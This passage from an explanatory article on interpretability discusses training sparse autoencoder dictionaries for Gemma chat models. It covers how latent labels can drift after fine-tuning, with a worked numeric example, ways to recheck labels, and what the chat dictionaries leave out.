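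Another option is to train a new dictionary on one narrow subject. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trains dictionaries for Gemma 2 from scratch on 49 million tokens of medical questions and answers. Common medical concepts are then more likely to get their own latents, but the new dictionary starts without labels and may describe other text badly.

| Recipe | Starting point | Training text | Mismatch it addresses |
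|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 fine-tuning | Base dictionary | 5 million tokens of the Pile | Model |
| First Gemma Scope, chat version | From scratch | Pretraining documents in a chat template | Model and part of the formatting |
| Smith and colleagues | From scratch or an existing dictionary | Chats with the model's replies | Model, formatting and text |
| Gemma Scope 2, chat version | Base dictionary | Gemma's replies to public prompts | Model, formatting and text |
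| *Resurrecting the Salmon* | From scratch | Medical questions and answers | Text, for one subject |

### Why the labels need checking again

A latent's label may no longer fit after its dictionary is fine-tuned, even though the latent keeps its number. Latent 500 in the chat dictionary starts out as a copy of latent 500 in the base dictionary. But the training objective rewards only low reconstruction error and few active latents, so the latent's meaning can change.

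A small change can be enough. Suppose a latent labelled "apologies" has the encoder direction $(1, 0)$ and fires above a threshold of 2. An apology has the activation $(3, 0)$ and a polite greeting has $(1, 3)$. Fine-tuning turns the encoder direction to $(0.8, 0.6)$:

$$\text{apology: } 3 \to 0.8 \times 3 = 2.4 \qquad \text{greeting: } 1 \to 0.8 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 3 = 2.6$$

Before fine-tuning, only the apology activated the latent. After fine-tuning, the greeting also activates it, and more strongly than the apology does. The decoder direction may not have changed, so a label based only on that direction would stay the same.

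McDougall and colleagues say, citing earlier results from DeepMind, that this kind of fine-tuning preserves the interpretability of the latents. But a latent's meaning can still change, so that it is as easy to describe as before but needs a different description. The label scores in their paper come from dictionaries for the base version of Gemma 3 1B, so they don't show whether latents in the chat dictionaries keep their meanings.

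Retesting all 262,000 latents would take a lot of compute. A quicker first check is to run the original and fine-tuned dictionaries on the same chats and correlate each latent's activations between the two. Latents with a low correlation should go through the full test first, along with any that a monitor relies on. A high correlation shows only that fine-tuning didn't change where the latent fires in chats, and the old label may have been wrong for chats from the start. If fine-tuning included resampling, the old labels of the reset latents no longer apply, because those latents keep only their index numbers.

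#### What chat dictionaries still leave out

The conversations used to train Gemma Scope 2's chat dictionaries don't appear to include tool use by agents. The dictionaries may also be weaker in some languages. Lieberum and colleagues found that the first Gemma Scope's base dictionaries did worst on a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings, probably because those dictionaries were trained mostly on English text.

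For agents, the practical first step is to write new labels from agent transcripts, as Yan and colleagues did for a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary. The obvious next step is to fine-tune a dictionary on such transcripts, but adding only a few may not be enough. Smith's team mixed the prompts from their harmful-request task into the fine-tuning text and saw no clear difference in the results.

By Templeton and colleagues' rule for rare names, a dictionary with 262,000 live latents would have about an even chance of learning something that appears once in every five transcripts the length of the Diplomacy games. Fine-tuning without resampling would probably need more examples than that, because most latents already represent something else.
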